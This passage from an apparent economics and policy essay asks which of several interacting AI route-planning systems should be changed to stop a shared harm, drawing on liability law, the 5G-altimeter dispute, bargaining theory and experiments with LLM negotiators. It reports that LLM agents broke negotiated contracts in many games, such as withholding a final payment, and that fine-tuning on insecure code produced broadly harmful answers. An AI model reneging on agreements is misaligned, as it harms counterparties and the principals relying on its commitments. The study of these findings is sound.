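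Fine-tuning is harder to confine to one behaviour. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The resulting model gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. An operator that fine-tunes a system to avoid one street would therefore need to test much more than its routes. Retraining takes longer still and needs at least as much testing.

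The evidence for interface rules is more relevant to harms caused by several interacting systems. One such rule, the shared compensation cap in Ma and colleagues' simulated company, worked without any change to the models. The other cases each involved one company's model, so they are better evidence of an intervention's speed and side effects than of how well it would stop such harms.

A cheap fix can cost more overall than an expensive one that always works if the cheap fix sometimes fails. Suppose new instructions would keep A off the street for $5,000 a month but would fail in three months out of ten, causing $100,000 in harm each time. The expected harm is then $30,000 a month, which brings the total to $35,000, so withdrawing A for $30,000 a month is better. If the instructions failed in only one month out of ten, the total would be $15,000, and the instructions would be better.

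Delay matters in the same way. Suppose A's operator could keep its vehicles away only by retraining the model, which takes three months, while B could leave at once. Waiting for A would mean $300,000 of harm in the first three months and then $30,000 a month for the other nine, for a total of $570,000 over the year. Moving B immediately would cost $540,000. It would be cheaper still, at $405,000, for B to leave for three months and return when A is ready to go, so the best system to change in the short term may differ from the best one to change permanently.

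#### Released weights

OpenAI could restore an old version in a day because everyone was using copies on servers it controlled. A developer that releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gives up that control. Anyone who has downloaded the file can copy, modify and run it without contacting the developer. The developer can publish a corrected version, stop distributing the old one and ask hosting sites to remove it, but it cannot delete or update copies on other people's machines. Unlike a carmaker, which can use registration records to trace owners during a recall, the developer may not know who has the model.

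The people running the copies can still change them, but the work then falls on many deployers instead of one developer. Suppose B is an open model that 45 delivery firms run separately, each sending one vehicle an hour down the street. Traffic is 15 vehicles an hour over the limit, so any 15 of the firms could fix the problem by leaving the street. Leaving might be easy for each firm, but someone would have to find the firms, persuade enough of them and check that they stayed away. That work belongs in the comparison too, and it could easily make A or C the better choice.

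### Changing the shared environment

Changing the point where the systems interact may cost less than changing any of the systems. Suppose the city could send every route-planning system a live signal with the number of additional vehicles the street can take that hour. The sensors, the software and the longer trips for diverted vehicles would cost $20,000 a month in total, which is $10,000 less than moving A, the cheapest of the three operators to move.

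The signal can be less disruptive because it diverts only the 15 vehicles that exceed the street's capacity, while withdrawing A diverts 50. Its benefit would also last longer. If A left and a new system, D, then added 40 vehicles an hour, traffic would rise from 65 to 105 and the harm would return. A working signal would divert the extra vehicles whichever system sent them.

But the signal works only if the operators' systems respond to it properly. If there is room for 15 more vehicles and all three systems receive this information at once, each might send 15. To prevent this, the city would have to allot the spaces or update the signal quickly enough. The signal also has to be fairly reliable. If it failed in one month out of ten, the expected harm would be $10,000 a month, and the signal would be no better than moving A.

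An investigator who asks each operator what it could change will not hear about this option, because none of them controls the street.

### Why "the developer" is not enough of an answer

Herbosch (2025) argues in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that the developer is generally the least-cost avoider. Developers choose the training data, design and safeguards, and they can spread the cost of precautions through their prices. AI systems are also so opaque that few others could find or fix a defect.

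Herbosch makes an exception for users who understand the risk. A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate can decide when to rely on it, so it makes little sense to hold only the developer accountable. Users of self-driving cars are less likely to understand what might go wrong, so Herbosch would leave more of the responsibility with the developer. In general, users should bear more responsibility when they can make a more informed choice.

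This is a sensible way to choose between a developer and its users, but it does not help much on the street, where A, B and C may each have a developer with full control over its own system. None of the three products has an obvious defect, and choosing among them requires a comparison between developers that is missing from the general argument. Someone other than a developer might also be able to make the cheapest change. If A's developer sold the system to delivery firms, those firms might be able to exclude one street in their settings, while the developer would have to change and retest a product used in many cities.

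The Learned Hand test for negligence has the same problem. Under this test, a party is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm. Each of the three operators could leave the street for less than the harm costs the households. If a court examined each operator separately and assumed that the other two would stay, it would find all three negligent, though only one needs to leave.

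Making developers liable could also make the cost comparison harder. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for holding developers liable, but warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage them from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. It calls for regulation before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts able to check what developers are doing. For interaction harms, such oversight could also let one body see several developers' costs at once.

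### A test case: 5G and aircraft altimeters

A long dispute over radio interference shows how this kind of comparison works. Aircraft carry radio altimeters, which measure height by bouncing a weak signal between 4.2 and 4.4 GHz off the ground. Before 2020, the neighbouring frequencies carried satellite and other low-powered signals that did not disturb the altimeters. Then the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial radio in the United States, opened 3.7 to 3.98 GHz to high-powered wireless services, including 5G. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains in *Requirements for Interference-Tolerant Radio Altimeter Systems* (2026) that these signals can make an altimeter give a wrong height or no height. Automatic landing and collision-avoidance systems depend on those readings.

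Many of the people in danger are customers of one side, unlike the households on the street. But the transmitters and the altimeters could each work properly without the other, and either side could do something about the problem.

GAO's *Spectrum Management*, a report from the audit office of the US Congress, distinguishes two ways in which neighbours on the radio spectrum interfere. A transmitter can leak energy into a receiver's frequencies, and a receiver can pick up energy from outside them. A filter on the transmitter reduces the leak, but it cannot stop a receiver such as an aircraft's altimeter from picking up the signal that the transmitter is supposed to send. A filter on the altimeter can block that signal, but not energy leaked into the altimeter's own frequencies. If both problems are serious, both devices need filters. Other measures might be enough alone, such as limiting transmitter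 power near airports or prohibiting landings that depend on the altimeter. Regulators can also change the shared environment by leaving an unused gap, called a guard band, between the two services, but then nobody else can use those frequencies.

#### The first round of changes

At first, both sides made changes. Wireless companies delayed some transmitters near airports by more than a year and limited their power. All 21 licence holders later agreed to keep such limits in place until January 2028. Airlines had to fit filters or new altimeters.

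The FAA and the airlines gave very different estimates of what the airlines' part would cost. In *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2023), the FAA estimated a total of about $35.2 million: 820 aircraft would need two or three filters each, at $10,040 a filter, and 180 would need new altimeters, at up to $80,000 an aircraft. IATA (2023), the international airline association, put the cost of upgrading whole fleets at more than $638 million. Fox Business' *Airline group warns FAA over 5G retrofitting plan* contrasted a similar figure from the airlines with an earlier government estimate of $26 million.

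Much of the gap may come from what each side counted. The FAA left out almost 7,000 US aircraft that it believed already had suitable equipment or were getting it. It also left out the costs of developing and certifying new equipment, and of delayed or cancelled flights, which it said it had no data to estimate. It raised its estimate for filters after SkyWest Airlines reported paying nearly twice as much. A regulator estimating the cost of changing an AI system could easily make similar omissions, especially if it counted the engineering work but not the disruption to users.

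#### The FCC's statement on receivers

In April 2023 the FCC set out how it would approach such conflicts. It had traditionally concentrated on transmitters, but its new policy gave both transmitters and receivers responsibility for reducing interference (FCC, 2023). According to a law firm's summary, *FCC Releases Policy Statement on Spectrum Management* (TLP, 2023), transmitters should send as little energy as possible outside their own frequencies, receivers should be able to cope with signals from outside theirs, and operators should not assume that a receiver designed for an older radio environment will always be protected.

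The FCC's list of what it would consider about receivers also includes how well they can resist interference, how many old ones are in use, how long ago their owners last upgraded them, and how practical an upgrade would be. Most of these factors affect how much a change would cost. Anyone claiming harmful interference should supply a reproducible quantitative model of both the transmitters and the receivers, which is a higher standard of evidence than showing that trouble began after a new service arrived.

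GAO points out that the statement is not binding. It also contains no formula for dividing the work, but it has had some influence. NTIA's *Receiver Interference Immunity Issues and Recommendations* (2025) recommended a similar statement from the agency that manages federal spectrum, along with inventories and tests of receivers already in use. The FCC cited the 2023 statement again in its next major decision on the same frequencies.

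#### The 2026 rules

That decision came in July 2026. The FCC's *Upper C-band (3.98–4.2 GHz)* (2026) makes another 160 MHz available for wireless services, up to 4.14 GHz. This will shrink the gap between those services and the altimeters' band from 220 MHz to 60 MHz. The FAA issued its matching altimeter rule at the same time.

Both sides have to change again. The FCC cut the energy that transmitters may leak into the altimeters' band to about one two-thousandth of the previous limit, measured at the transmitter, and limited transmitting antennas to a height of 450 feet. Airlines must have altimeters that tolerate the new signals by 30 December 2030, the day before the new services may begin. Most other affected aircraft have until 31 October 2034. The two rules cover about 62,800 altimeters on 43,600 aircraft, and the FAA expects the replacements to cost between $4.8 billion and $7.1 billion.

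Some aircraft owners will pay for a second altimeter upgrade within a few years, because altimeters that can withstand the 2023 signals may not withstand the new ones. The FAA had called its 2023 directive an interim measure, since the international standard for better altimeters was not ready. The first round of filters may still have been worth the money, because it let aircraft keep landing in bad weather until then. But anyone who compared the two sides' costs in 2023 assuming the first upgrade would last would have underestimated the cost of changing the altimeters.

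Replacing the altimeters is probably worth it if the alternative is to leave the frequencies unused. The FCC cites an estimate, prepared for the wireless industry, that the new spectrum could bring consumers $388 billion in benefits. Two percent of that would exceed the $7.1 billion cost. But the regulators may have missed a cheaper way for the two services to coexist. Congress had required the FCC to auction only 100 MHz. Stopping there could have left a gap of 120 MHz, which might have allowed cheaper altimeters. Gulfstream, an aircraft manufacturer, asked for filters on the transmitters. Another commenter argued that the existing limits had kept flights safe and doubted that the new altimeters were necessary.

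The FCC also treated who had to change and who had to pay as separate questions. Airlines wanted to be reimbursed for their actual costs, while the wireless industry objected to applying the FCC's usual relocation scheme to services that were not being relocated. The FCC decided to require winning bidders to pay fixed rebates to US aircraft owners as a condition of their licences. The FAA estimates the rebates at $3.8 billion to $5.6 billion, and FCC officials expected the whole transition budget, including the rebates, to be well below what the auction would raise. Foreign airlines and other foreign operators must make the same change without a rebate, which will cost them roughly $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

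## Whether the operators would agree on a fix by themselves

Suppose a court orders C to end the harm on the original street but doesn't say how. C could leave, at a cost of $60,000 a month, or pay A to leave instead. A would accept anything above its cost of $30,000, and C would pay anything below $60,000, so both gain at any price in between. At $40,000, for example, A makes $10,000 a month and C saves $20,000. B would also leave for a little over $45,000, so if C can get competing offers from A and B, A cannot charge more than that.

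The court chose the system that is most expensive to move, but under the operators' deal the cheapest one moves instead. If operators could always reach such deals, nobody else would need to compare their costs. But this deal has only two parties, who know each other's costs and can trust each other to keep their word, and real operators may have none of these advantages.

### Costs that only one side knows

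A's operator knows how much it would lose by leaving, while C's operator can only guess. So A's operator has a reason to overstate the loss, and C's operator has a reason to pretend that leaving would be easy. If both exaggerate too much, they miss a deal that would have helped both.

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no bargaining procedure can fully solve this problem. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for what is being sold, where the two values are independent and their possible ranges overlap. If both sides act in their own interest, take part voluntarily and receive no outside money, no form of haggling, sealed bidding or any other procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the thing more than the seller does.

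A deal that would benefit both sides can still fail. Suppose the court had ordered B to end the harm. A and B each know their own cost and think the other's is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100,000. Each submits a sealed figure, and if B's offer is at least as high as A's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983) found an equilibrium for this procedure, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone. B offers two-thirds of its own cost plus $8,333, and A asks for two-thirds of its own cost plus $25,000. If B's cost is $45,000 and A's is $30,000, B offers $38,333 and A asks for $45,000. They make no deal, so B leaves, which costs $15,000 a month more than necessary.

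If C were bargaining with A under the same rules, it would offer $48,333 and they would trade at $46,667. In this equilibrium, a deal happens only when the two costs differ by at least $25,000. With costs scaled from 0 to 1, the expected gain would be 1/6 if every worthwhile deal went ahead, but it is only 9/64 with the 1/4 minimum difference. The parties capture 27/32 of the possible gains, or about 84%, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average in this example. The parties miss seven of every 16 worthwhile deals, the ones that would have saved the least.

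So hidden costs interfere most with an agreement when two systems cost about the same to change, which is also when choosing the wrong one wastes the least money. They don't interfere if the ranges of possible costs don't overlap. If everyone knew that A's cost was below $40,000 and C's was above $50,000, C's operator could pay A's operator $45,000 to make the change.

The problem also occurs in practice. Abildtrup, Jensen and Dubgaard (2012) studied Danish waterworks that tried to pay farmers to change how they cultivated their land. The farmers knew more about their own costs than the waterworks did and used this to ask for too much, which may have led the waterworks to break off talks.

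### Hold-outs

On the busier street, two systems must leave, so a deal needs the consent of both their operators. Suppose the operators may use the street as they please, and the city bargains on behalf of the households, who lose $100,000 a month. The cheapest fix is for A and B to leave, which costs $75,000 and leaves $25,000 to share.

A knows that the city can't do without it, because the only pair that excludes A is B and C, which costs $105,000, more than the harm. If B asked only for its cost of $45,000, A could therefore demand up to $55,000. B is easier to replace, but its replacement, C, would want at least $60,000, so B can demand almost that much if A asks only for its cost. The city could afford either demand alone, but together they come to about $115,000, more than the harm. The households therefore keep losing $100,000 a month, even though $75,000 would cover both operators'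 costs.

Signing the operators one at a time creates another problem. If the city signs a contract to pay B $45,000 whatever happens next, A can then demand almost $60,000, the price of replacing it with C, which brings the total to nearly $105,000. A city that foresees this won't sign with B. It would do better to sign A first, because B's demand would then bring the total to at most $90,000. But the last to sign has the strongest position, so A may refuse to go first. The city could make each contract depend on the other, so that it never pays for half a fix, but A and B could still ask for too much in total.

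### Free-riding

Paying for a fix raises a different problem, because those who don't pay benefit too. On the original street, if the operators hold the entitlement, the 500 households could pay A its $30,000 by contributing $60 each, and each would avoid a $200 loss. But any one household would get a quiet street for nothing if the others paid.

*Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* (Dixit and Olson, 2000) showed that this can prevent a deal even when bargaining is free and everyone knows everyone's costs. In its model, people first decide whether to take part, and those who do then bargain perfectly. On the street, 150 households paying $200 each would only break even, so the deal is worth making only if at least 151 come. If exactly 151 came and split the cost equally, each would gain $1.32, while each household that stayed home would gain the full $200.

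A household therefore benefits from coming only if exactly 150 others come. With fewer, the meeting achieves nothing, and with more, the deal would go ahead without that household. The households could agree on a group of 151, but each would prefer not to be in it. If they all decide independently, with the same probability of attending, there are two equilibria. In one, nobody comes. In the other, each household comes with a probability of about 0.3%, so on average one or two of the 500 attend.

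Agreement is even harder when losses are hidden. Suppose the traffic costs some households nothing and others $400 a month, and each household knows only its own loss. Any household can say the traffic doesn't bother it to avoid paying, and in a group of 500 its answer will almost never decide whether the deal goes ahead. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that if the cost of a fix is proportional to the size of the group, the chance that any voluntary, self-financing scheme pays for it falls towards zero as the group grows, even when the total benefit almost certainly exceeds the cost. The result does not hold if even the least affected household is known to lose more than its share of the cost, since everyone would then be better off paying a flat charge of $60.

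The operators can free-ride too. If the households hold the entitlement and can collect their losses from all three operators, B and C both want A to leave. Either could afford to pay A's whole $30,000, but each would rather the other paid. Two companies will probably settle this eventually, but each month they wait adds $100,000 to the bill.

### Deals that keep coming apart

With three or more parties, a deal can also fail because, however the gains are divided, some group could do better by making its own deal. Economists call a division stable if no group could do better this way, and they call the set of all stable divisions the core, so a deal fails for this reason when the core is empty.

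Suppose that the harm on the busier street is $150,000 a month, and the city offers that whole amount to whichever two operators leave. After paying their own costs, A and B would have $75,000 to share, A and C $60,000, and B and C $45,000. The bargaining might go like this:

| Deal | Who leaves | A's profit | B's profit | C's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A and B | $37,500 | $37,500 | $0 |
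| Second | A and C | $45,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Third | B and C | $0 | $20,000 | $25,000 |
| Fourth | A and B | $45,000 | $30,000 | $0 |

Each new deal is better for both operators who make it. C could respond to the fourth deal by offering A $50,000, and the cycle would continue. A deal would stop the cycle only if it gave A and B at least $75,000 between them, A and C at least $60,000, and B and C at least $45,000. These amounts count each operator twice, so the three would need at least half their sum, or $90,000, but the most they can make is $75,000.

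At the original harm of $100,000, the cycle stops. A and B have $25,000 to share, and C can offer A no more than $10,000, so any split that gives A at least $10,000 is stable.

Aivazian and Callen (1981) raised this problem in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*, using two factories whose smoke harms a laundry. The best outcome is for both factories to close, which leaves the three firms with $40,000 a day in total. But if the factories have the right to pollute, it would take $41,000 to give every pair of firms as much as it could earn by making its own deal, so some pair can always gain by abandoning the current agreement. If the laundry has the right to clean air, it can secure the $40,000 by itself and the outcome is stable. Who holds the right therefore affects whether the best outcome lasts, as well as who pays for it. Contracts with penalties for backing out would also stop the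 cycle of broken agreements, though an operator expecting a better offer might be slow to sign one.

### Competition law

A deal that works economically may still be illegal. If A and C compete for the same customers, C paying A to leave a street could look like two rivals dividing a market. American courts generally condemn such agreements without asking whether they did any good, although they are more lenient towards a restriction that is necessary for a useful joint project. European Union law can exempt an agreement if it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them and restricts competition no more than necessary. A narrow deal to protect 500 households might be legal under either system, but the operators couldn't be sure in advance. Their lawyers might object even to sharing the traffic and cost figures needed to find the cheapest fix.

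Agreements about prices carry the most legal risk. The two Amazon booksellers could have ended their price spiral by agreeing which of them would lower its multiplier, but competitors would then have been agreeing on prices. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court condemned agreements that push prices down as well as up, and in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982) it ruled against doctors who had agreed on maximum fees. Either bookseller could lawfully have changed its own pricing rule independently, but discussing which of them should do it would have been legally dangerous.

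Agreements about technology can also break the law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI operators who agreed to make the cheapest fix and nothing better could face a similar accusation.

Letting AI agents negotiate would not remove this risk. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026), in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance*, want agents to negotiate copyright licences for authors and users, but they list collusion as one way such a market could fail and call for outside supervision. A regulator could approve a deal between operators in advance, but the operators would then not be settling the matter by themselves.

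### How people bargain

People often bargain better than the theory predicts, at least in a laboratory. For *The Coase Theorem: Some Experimental Tests* (1982), Hoffman and Spitzer had students bargain over a list of outcomes that paid each of them different amounts. In the two-person version, a coin toss decided which student could choose the outcome alone. That student could take $12 by doing so, but the pair could make $14 in total by choosing a different outcome and sharing the money. About nine groups in ten chose the outcome with the highest total.

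The students divided the money less selfishly than expected. Many pairs took $7 each, although the student in charge could have taken $12 without the other's consent. This supports Coase's prediction about efficiency, but it suggests that the students cared about fairness as well as money. Companies answerable to shareholders might be less willing to give up money for fairness.

These students also knew each other's payoffs. McKelvey and Page (2000), in *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Private Information in the Coase Theorem*, had people bargain without that knowledge. The outcomes were less efficient and stayed closer to the one the starting entitlement favoured, roughly as we would expect from Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

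Evidence from real disputes is more discouraging. For *Do Parties to Nuisance Cases Bargain after Judgment?*, Farnsworth (1999) interviewed the lawyers from 20 disputes between neighbours in which a court had granted or refused an order to stop a nuisance. None of the parties bargained after the judgment. The lawyers mostly thought there would have been no bargaining if the other side had won either. They blamed the neighbours' hostility to each other and their dislike of trading rights for cash.

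These people had already failed to settle before trial, so they were probably more hostile than most. Three route-planning companies would have less reason to hate one another. But the households might well refuse to pay the company that had filled their street with traffic, however good the price.

### The case for AI negotiators

Several economists and technologists expect AI agents to make bargaining much easier. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues write that agents may be able to do the work behind transaction costs, from learning prices to checking compliance, for almost nothing. But they warn that even if every person and firm has good reason to use an agent, the overall result may be poor where agents impose costs on one another or some parties know more than others.

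Krier is more optimistic in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, which uses an example much like the street. Each resident has an agent, and these agents set a price for entering their street based on how much the residents mind diesel fumes. A delivery truck's agent either pays or takes another route. If a factory wants to pollute more, the agents of 10,000 residents can join together almost instantly and set a single price. Legal work that costs $10,000 today might cost pennies.

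Krier recognises that some people would still hold out for absurd prices, and proposes three remedies. The first is a bargaining club. When a developer wants to build in a neighbourhood, each homeowner privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the figures into one take-it-or-leave-it price. Krier argues that because every homeowner receives the same price, exaggerating cannot increase anyone's payment and only risks losing the deal.

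That is true for a homeowner whose figure doesn't affect the price. But if everyone has to consent, whoever enters the highest figure sets the price, because the common price can't be lower than that. On the busier street, the city would have to pay B's figure to both A and B. If B raised it from $45,000 to $50,000, the city's bill would rise from $90,000 to $100,000, which it could still just afford. The club makes it harder for A to hold out but gives B a new reason to exaggerate.

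Krier's second remedy is a regular fee based on the price an owner claims. At a rate of 10%, asking for $55,000 instead of $30,000 would cost A an extra $2,500 a month. The third remedy is to make anyone who blocks a deal compensate those who would have gained from it. Both would discourage hold-outs, but a company planning to hold out has no reason to sign up, so somebody would have to impose them. The third also comes close to making the operators liable for the harm, which would take away the entitlement that lets them hold out. Krier accepts that society still has to decide who starts with which rights and courts have to enforce the deals.

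### Experiments with AI negotiators

Recent experiments show that language models are very good at reaching agreement. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran 15,000 negotiations among five models from 2025. Each buyer had a secret maximum price and each seller a secret minimum. When some price suited both, average deal rates ranged from 86 to 98%, depending on the model and whether it was buying or selling. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem rules out a 100% rate but allows rates this high. The models could also look up past prices, which made it easier to guess what the other side would accept.

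How the agents divided the gains depended heavily on the models. OpenAI's o3 closed the most deals in both roles and captured the largest share. When no price suited both sides, the agents should have made no deal, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of its negotiations with o3. If A's operator used a weak negotiator on the street, A might agree to leave for less than it would lose by leaving.

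In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested nine models on a harder problem. A buyer who knew how well a product would sell negotiated its quantity and price with a seller who didn't. Across 9,840 negotiations, the agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible gains. They took about three rounds, while fully rational parties would have needed 1.25 on average. The instructions said that each round of delay made a deal less valuable, and by that measure delay lost another 21 to 34% of the possible gains. In practice the loss could be much smaller, since a round between two agents takes seconds. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

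A high agreement rate is weak evidence that the agreements are good. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had newer models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol) negotiate multi-week catering contracts. The models agreed in 159 of 162 negotiations, but only 84.9% of the contracts could be expected to benefit both sides. In one setting with very uncertain prices and deliveries, only three of the nine model pairings produced contracts that met this standard on average. The agents left out terms for what would happen if something went wrong, and a simple program that started with high demands and gradually lowered them did better.

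In a separate test, each agent carried out a contract with a partner programmed to keep its side as long as the agent did. Depending on the model and its role, the agents broke the contract in 16 to 90% of games. The highest rate was for GPT-5.6-Sol as a customer, which typically withheld the last payment once it had received everything it ordered. The researchers had told the agents only to maximise their own payoff. Telling them not to break contracts, or that they would deal with the same partner again, lowered the rates to between 2.8 and 13.1%, but the agents earned less.

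On the street, this would matter less if C paid A monthly, because A could send its vehicles back if C stopped paying. It would matter more if A had to spend $60,000 on engineering at the start and relied on later payments to recover it.

Enforcing agreements with software can help. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, where each often needed the other to pay for some of its moves. Without contracts, the agents failed to make 32% of the payments they had promised. When they could negotiate a contract that software carried out, their joint score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. Contracts in ordinary language, interpreted by another model, worked less well. With these, both agents finished 46% of the time on boards where each needed the other, compared with 61% without a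 contract and 79% with a software contract. The agents seem to have relied too much on the written agreement and made too few of the further trades they needed. The six models were mostly older or smaller than those that Sajja and colleagues tested, so newer ones might do better.

All four studies involved two parties at a time. Their results are encouraging for a deal between C and A, but the studies don't test what happens when several parties must consent to a fix, when hundreds of households have to contribute, or when a third operator can make a better offer.

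### What cheap negotiation would leave unsolved

Cheap negotiation would still solve some problems. If agents could contact all 500 households, draft the contract and monitor the traffic for a few cents a household, organising them would cost far less than the $140 a household at which their deal with A would fail. Agents might also help neighbours like Farnsworth's, who refused to talk to each other, if those neighbours were willing to let an agent negotiate for them.

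But the theorems about hidden costs and free-riding already assume that communication takes no time or effort. Faster agents would not make A more honest about its cost or give a household a better reason to contribute. If the core is empty, they would cycle through the same deals faster. Competition law would restrict them as much as it restricts people.

*The AI Layoff Trap* makes a related argument about firms that replace workers with AI. Suppose that automating one job saves a firm $3,000, but the displaced worker spends $10,000 less on the industry's products. If ten firms share that loss equally, the firm that automates loses only $1,000 of sales and gains $2,000 overall, while the other nine lose $9,000 between them. Every firm therefore automates whatever the others do, even though they would all be better off if none did.

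Negotiating doesn't change these figures. If *M* of the *N* firms agree to act together, they take account of only *M*/*N* of the lost sales. A group of eight out of ten would still ignore the fifth of the loss that falls on the other two, and any member could gain by secretly breaking the agreement. The paper concludes that the obstacle is the firms' incentives, not the cost of negotiating. Its argument depends partly on assuming that firms can't see how far their rivals have automated, so they can't write an enforceable contract about it.

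B and C would face the same temptation on the street. Once A leaves, traffic falls to 65 vehicles an hour, and B and C can add 35 before the harm returns. Each would collect all the revenue from its extra vehicles, while the households would suffer the harm if traffic went over the limit. A deal that only pays A to leave could therefore fail within months, so the operators would also have to agree to cap B's and C's traffic. They could check compliance more easily than the automating firms could, because anyone can count vehicles on a street. If the fix were a change inside a model, such as retraining it to respond differently to other agents, the other operators would find it much harder to tell whether they had got what they paid for.

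## When each operator knows only its own cost of change

To find the system that is cheapest to change, someone has to know what each change would cost, but each operator knows only its own cost and guesses at the others'. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, asked what happens when a court makes the least-cost avoider pay for the harm and the parties can't tell in advance which of them it is. They had in mind accidents that either of two strangers could prevent alone, with no chance to talk first, such as two barges about to collide or someone drowning in a river with a bystander on each bank.

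They argue that both parties will then do too little. A party that acts bears the whole cost but removes the risk of liability for both. Each therefore relies partly on the other, and sometimes neither acts.

### A model with two operators

In a hypothetical case, only two operators use a street, and either could end the harm by leaving. The harm, *h*, is $100, and each operator's cost of leaving is equally likely to be anything from zero to $100. Both know this range, but each knows only its own cost. They decide at the same time, and each leaves if its cost is at or below some cut-off.

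If neither leaves, the court makes the one with the lower cost pay the $100. An operator that stays therefore pays only if the other also stays and has the higher cost. Write the cut-off as a fraction *x* of the harm. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa give each of these conditions a probability of 1 − *x* at the cut-off and multiply them, so staying costs (1 − *x*)²*h* on average. An operator exactly at the cut-off is indifferent between leaving and staying, which means that

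*x* = (1 − *x*)², or *x*² − 3*x* + 1 = 0.

The solution is *x* = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382, so each operator leaves only if that costs $38.20 or less.

This calculation wrongly treats the two conditions as independent. If the other operator stays, its cost must be above the cut-off, so it is higher than the cost of an operator at the cut-off. The probability that both conditions hold is therefore 1 − *x*, without the square. That gives *x* = 1 − *x*, and the cut-off rises to $50. With this correction, holding the lower-cost operator liable works as well in this example as the fines that Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa recommend instead.

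### What the lack of information costs

The best outcome would be for the operator with the lower cost to leave every time. The smaller of two costs drawn from this range averages a third of $100, so the expected cost to society would be about $33.30.

A regulator that knew neither cost could always name the same operator to leave. That operator's cost would average $50, and the harm would never occur. The regulator could instead fine each operator $50 for staying, and each would then leave if its cost were $50 or less.

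With any common cut-off *t*, each operator leaves with probability *t*/100 and spends *t*/2 on average when it does. Together they spend an average of *t*²/100. The harm occurs with probability (1 − *t*/100)², so the expected total is

*t*²/100 + 100(1 − *t*/100)².

A cut-off of $50 results in $25 of spending and $25 of harm, while a cut-off of $38.20 results in $14.60 of spending and $38.20 of harm.

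A court could also split the loss equally, whatever the two costs were. If both operators stay, each then pays $50, so each operator's cut-off satisfies *t* = 50(1 − *t*/100), which gives $33.30. The expected total is $11.10 of spending plus $44.40 of harm.

| Rule | Each operator leaves if its cost is | Expected total cost | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both costs known | The lower of the two | $33.30 | 0% |
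| One operator always named | Anything, for the named one | $50.00 | 0% |
| $50 fine for staying | $50.00 or less | $50.00 | 25% |
| Liability on the cheaper, as published | $38.20 or less | $52.80 | 38% |
| Liability on the cheaper, corrected | $50.00 or less | $50.00 | 25% |
| Equal split | $33.30 or less | $55.60 | 44% |

The published cut-offs, and the $50 totals for fines and for naming one operator, come from Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa's paper. The other figures are derived from their model. The totals exclude fines and damages because these only move money from one party to another.

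Revealing the costs would therefore save up to $16.70, the difference between $50 and $33.30. With fines, half of that amount is lost in the quarter of cases where both operators leave and the more expensive departure is wasted. The other half is lost in the quarter where both stay, although either could have prevented the harm for less than $100.

The information is worth less if the regulator has a good idea of which system is cheaper to change. If the second operator's cost were known to be between zero and $50, always naming that operator would cost $25 on average. Knowing both costs exactly would lower the average only to $20.80, so an expensive investigation would be hard to justify.

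The equal split does worst because each operator weighs the full cost of its own change against only half of the harm. Guttel and Leshem, in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability*, find a similar problem when courts divide damages in proportion to responsibility. The parties take too little care when one's precautions can replace another's, and too much when the precautions work best together, because they then compete for smaller shares of the blame. Sharing can still be useful alongside a standard of care. Golding (1982), in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts with Uncertainty*, showed that when the injurers know more than the court, letting one recover part of the damages from another can improve on leaving the whole loss with whichever one the victim sues.

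### Fines and refunds

The fine works because an operator that stays pays it whether or not harm follows. Each operator only has to compare its own cost of leaving with $50 and can ignore what the other might do. The regulator needs to know the range of likely costs and whether each operator left, but not what leaving would cost either of them.

Awkwardly, if one operator leaves and the street becomes quiet, the other still pays $50 for staying. The operators also must not be liable for the harm on top of the fine, or they would have reason to do more than the regulator intended. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa acknowledge that their comparison assumes an ideal regulator that firms cannot capture.

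A court could reach the same cut-off by announcing in advance that any operator able to leave for $50 or less must do so or be liable for the harm. But it would then need to find out what leaving would have cost each operator that stayed.

Cooter and Porat propose a rule for cases where a regulator can measure the total harm but not each party's contribution. Each party is liable for all of the excessive harm, meaning the harm above the best achievable level. If that level is zero in the two-operator example, each operator pays $100 when both stay. The cut-off is again $50, and the regulator doesn't have to check either operator's conduct or costs. The regulator collects $200 for $100 of harm, the same multiple counting that made the tax on A, B and C look excessive. Here the extra money serves to make each operator weigh the whole harm and not just a share of it.

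Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa also recommend what they call precaution cost liability. If one operator leaves at a cost of $45 and it turns out that the other could have left for $30, the second operator has to refund the first's $45. If both had stayed, the second would have had to pay for the harm. It bears the cost of prevention whichever operator leaves, so it should gain nothing by waiting for the other to act.

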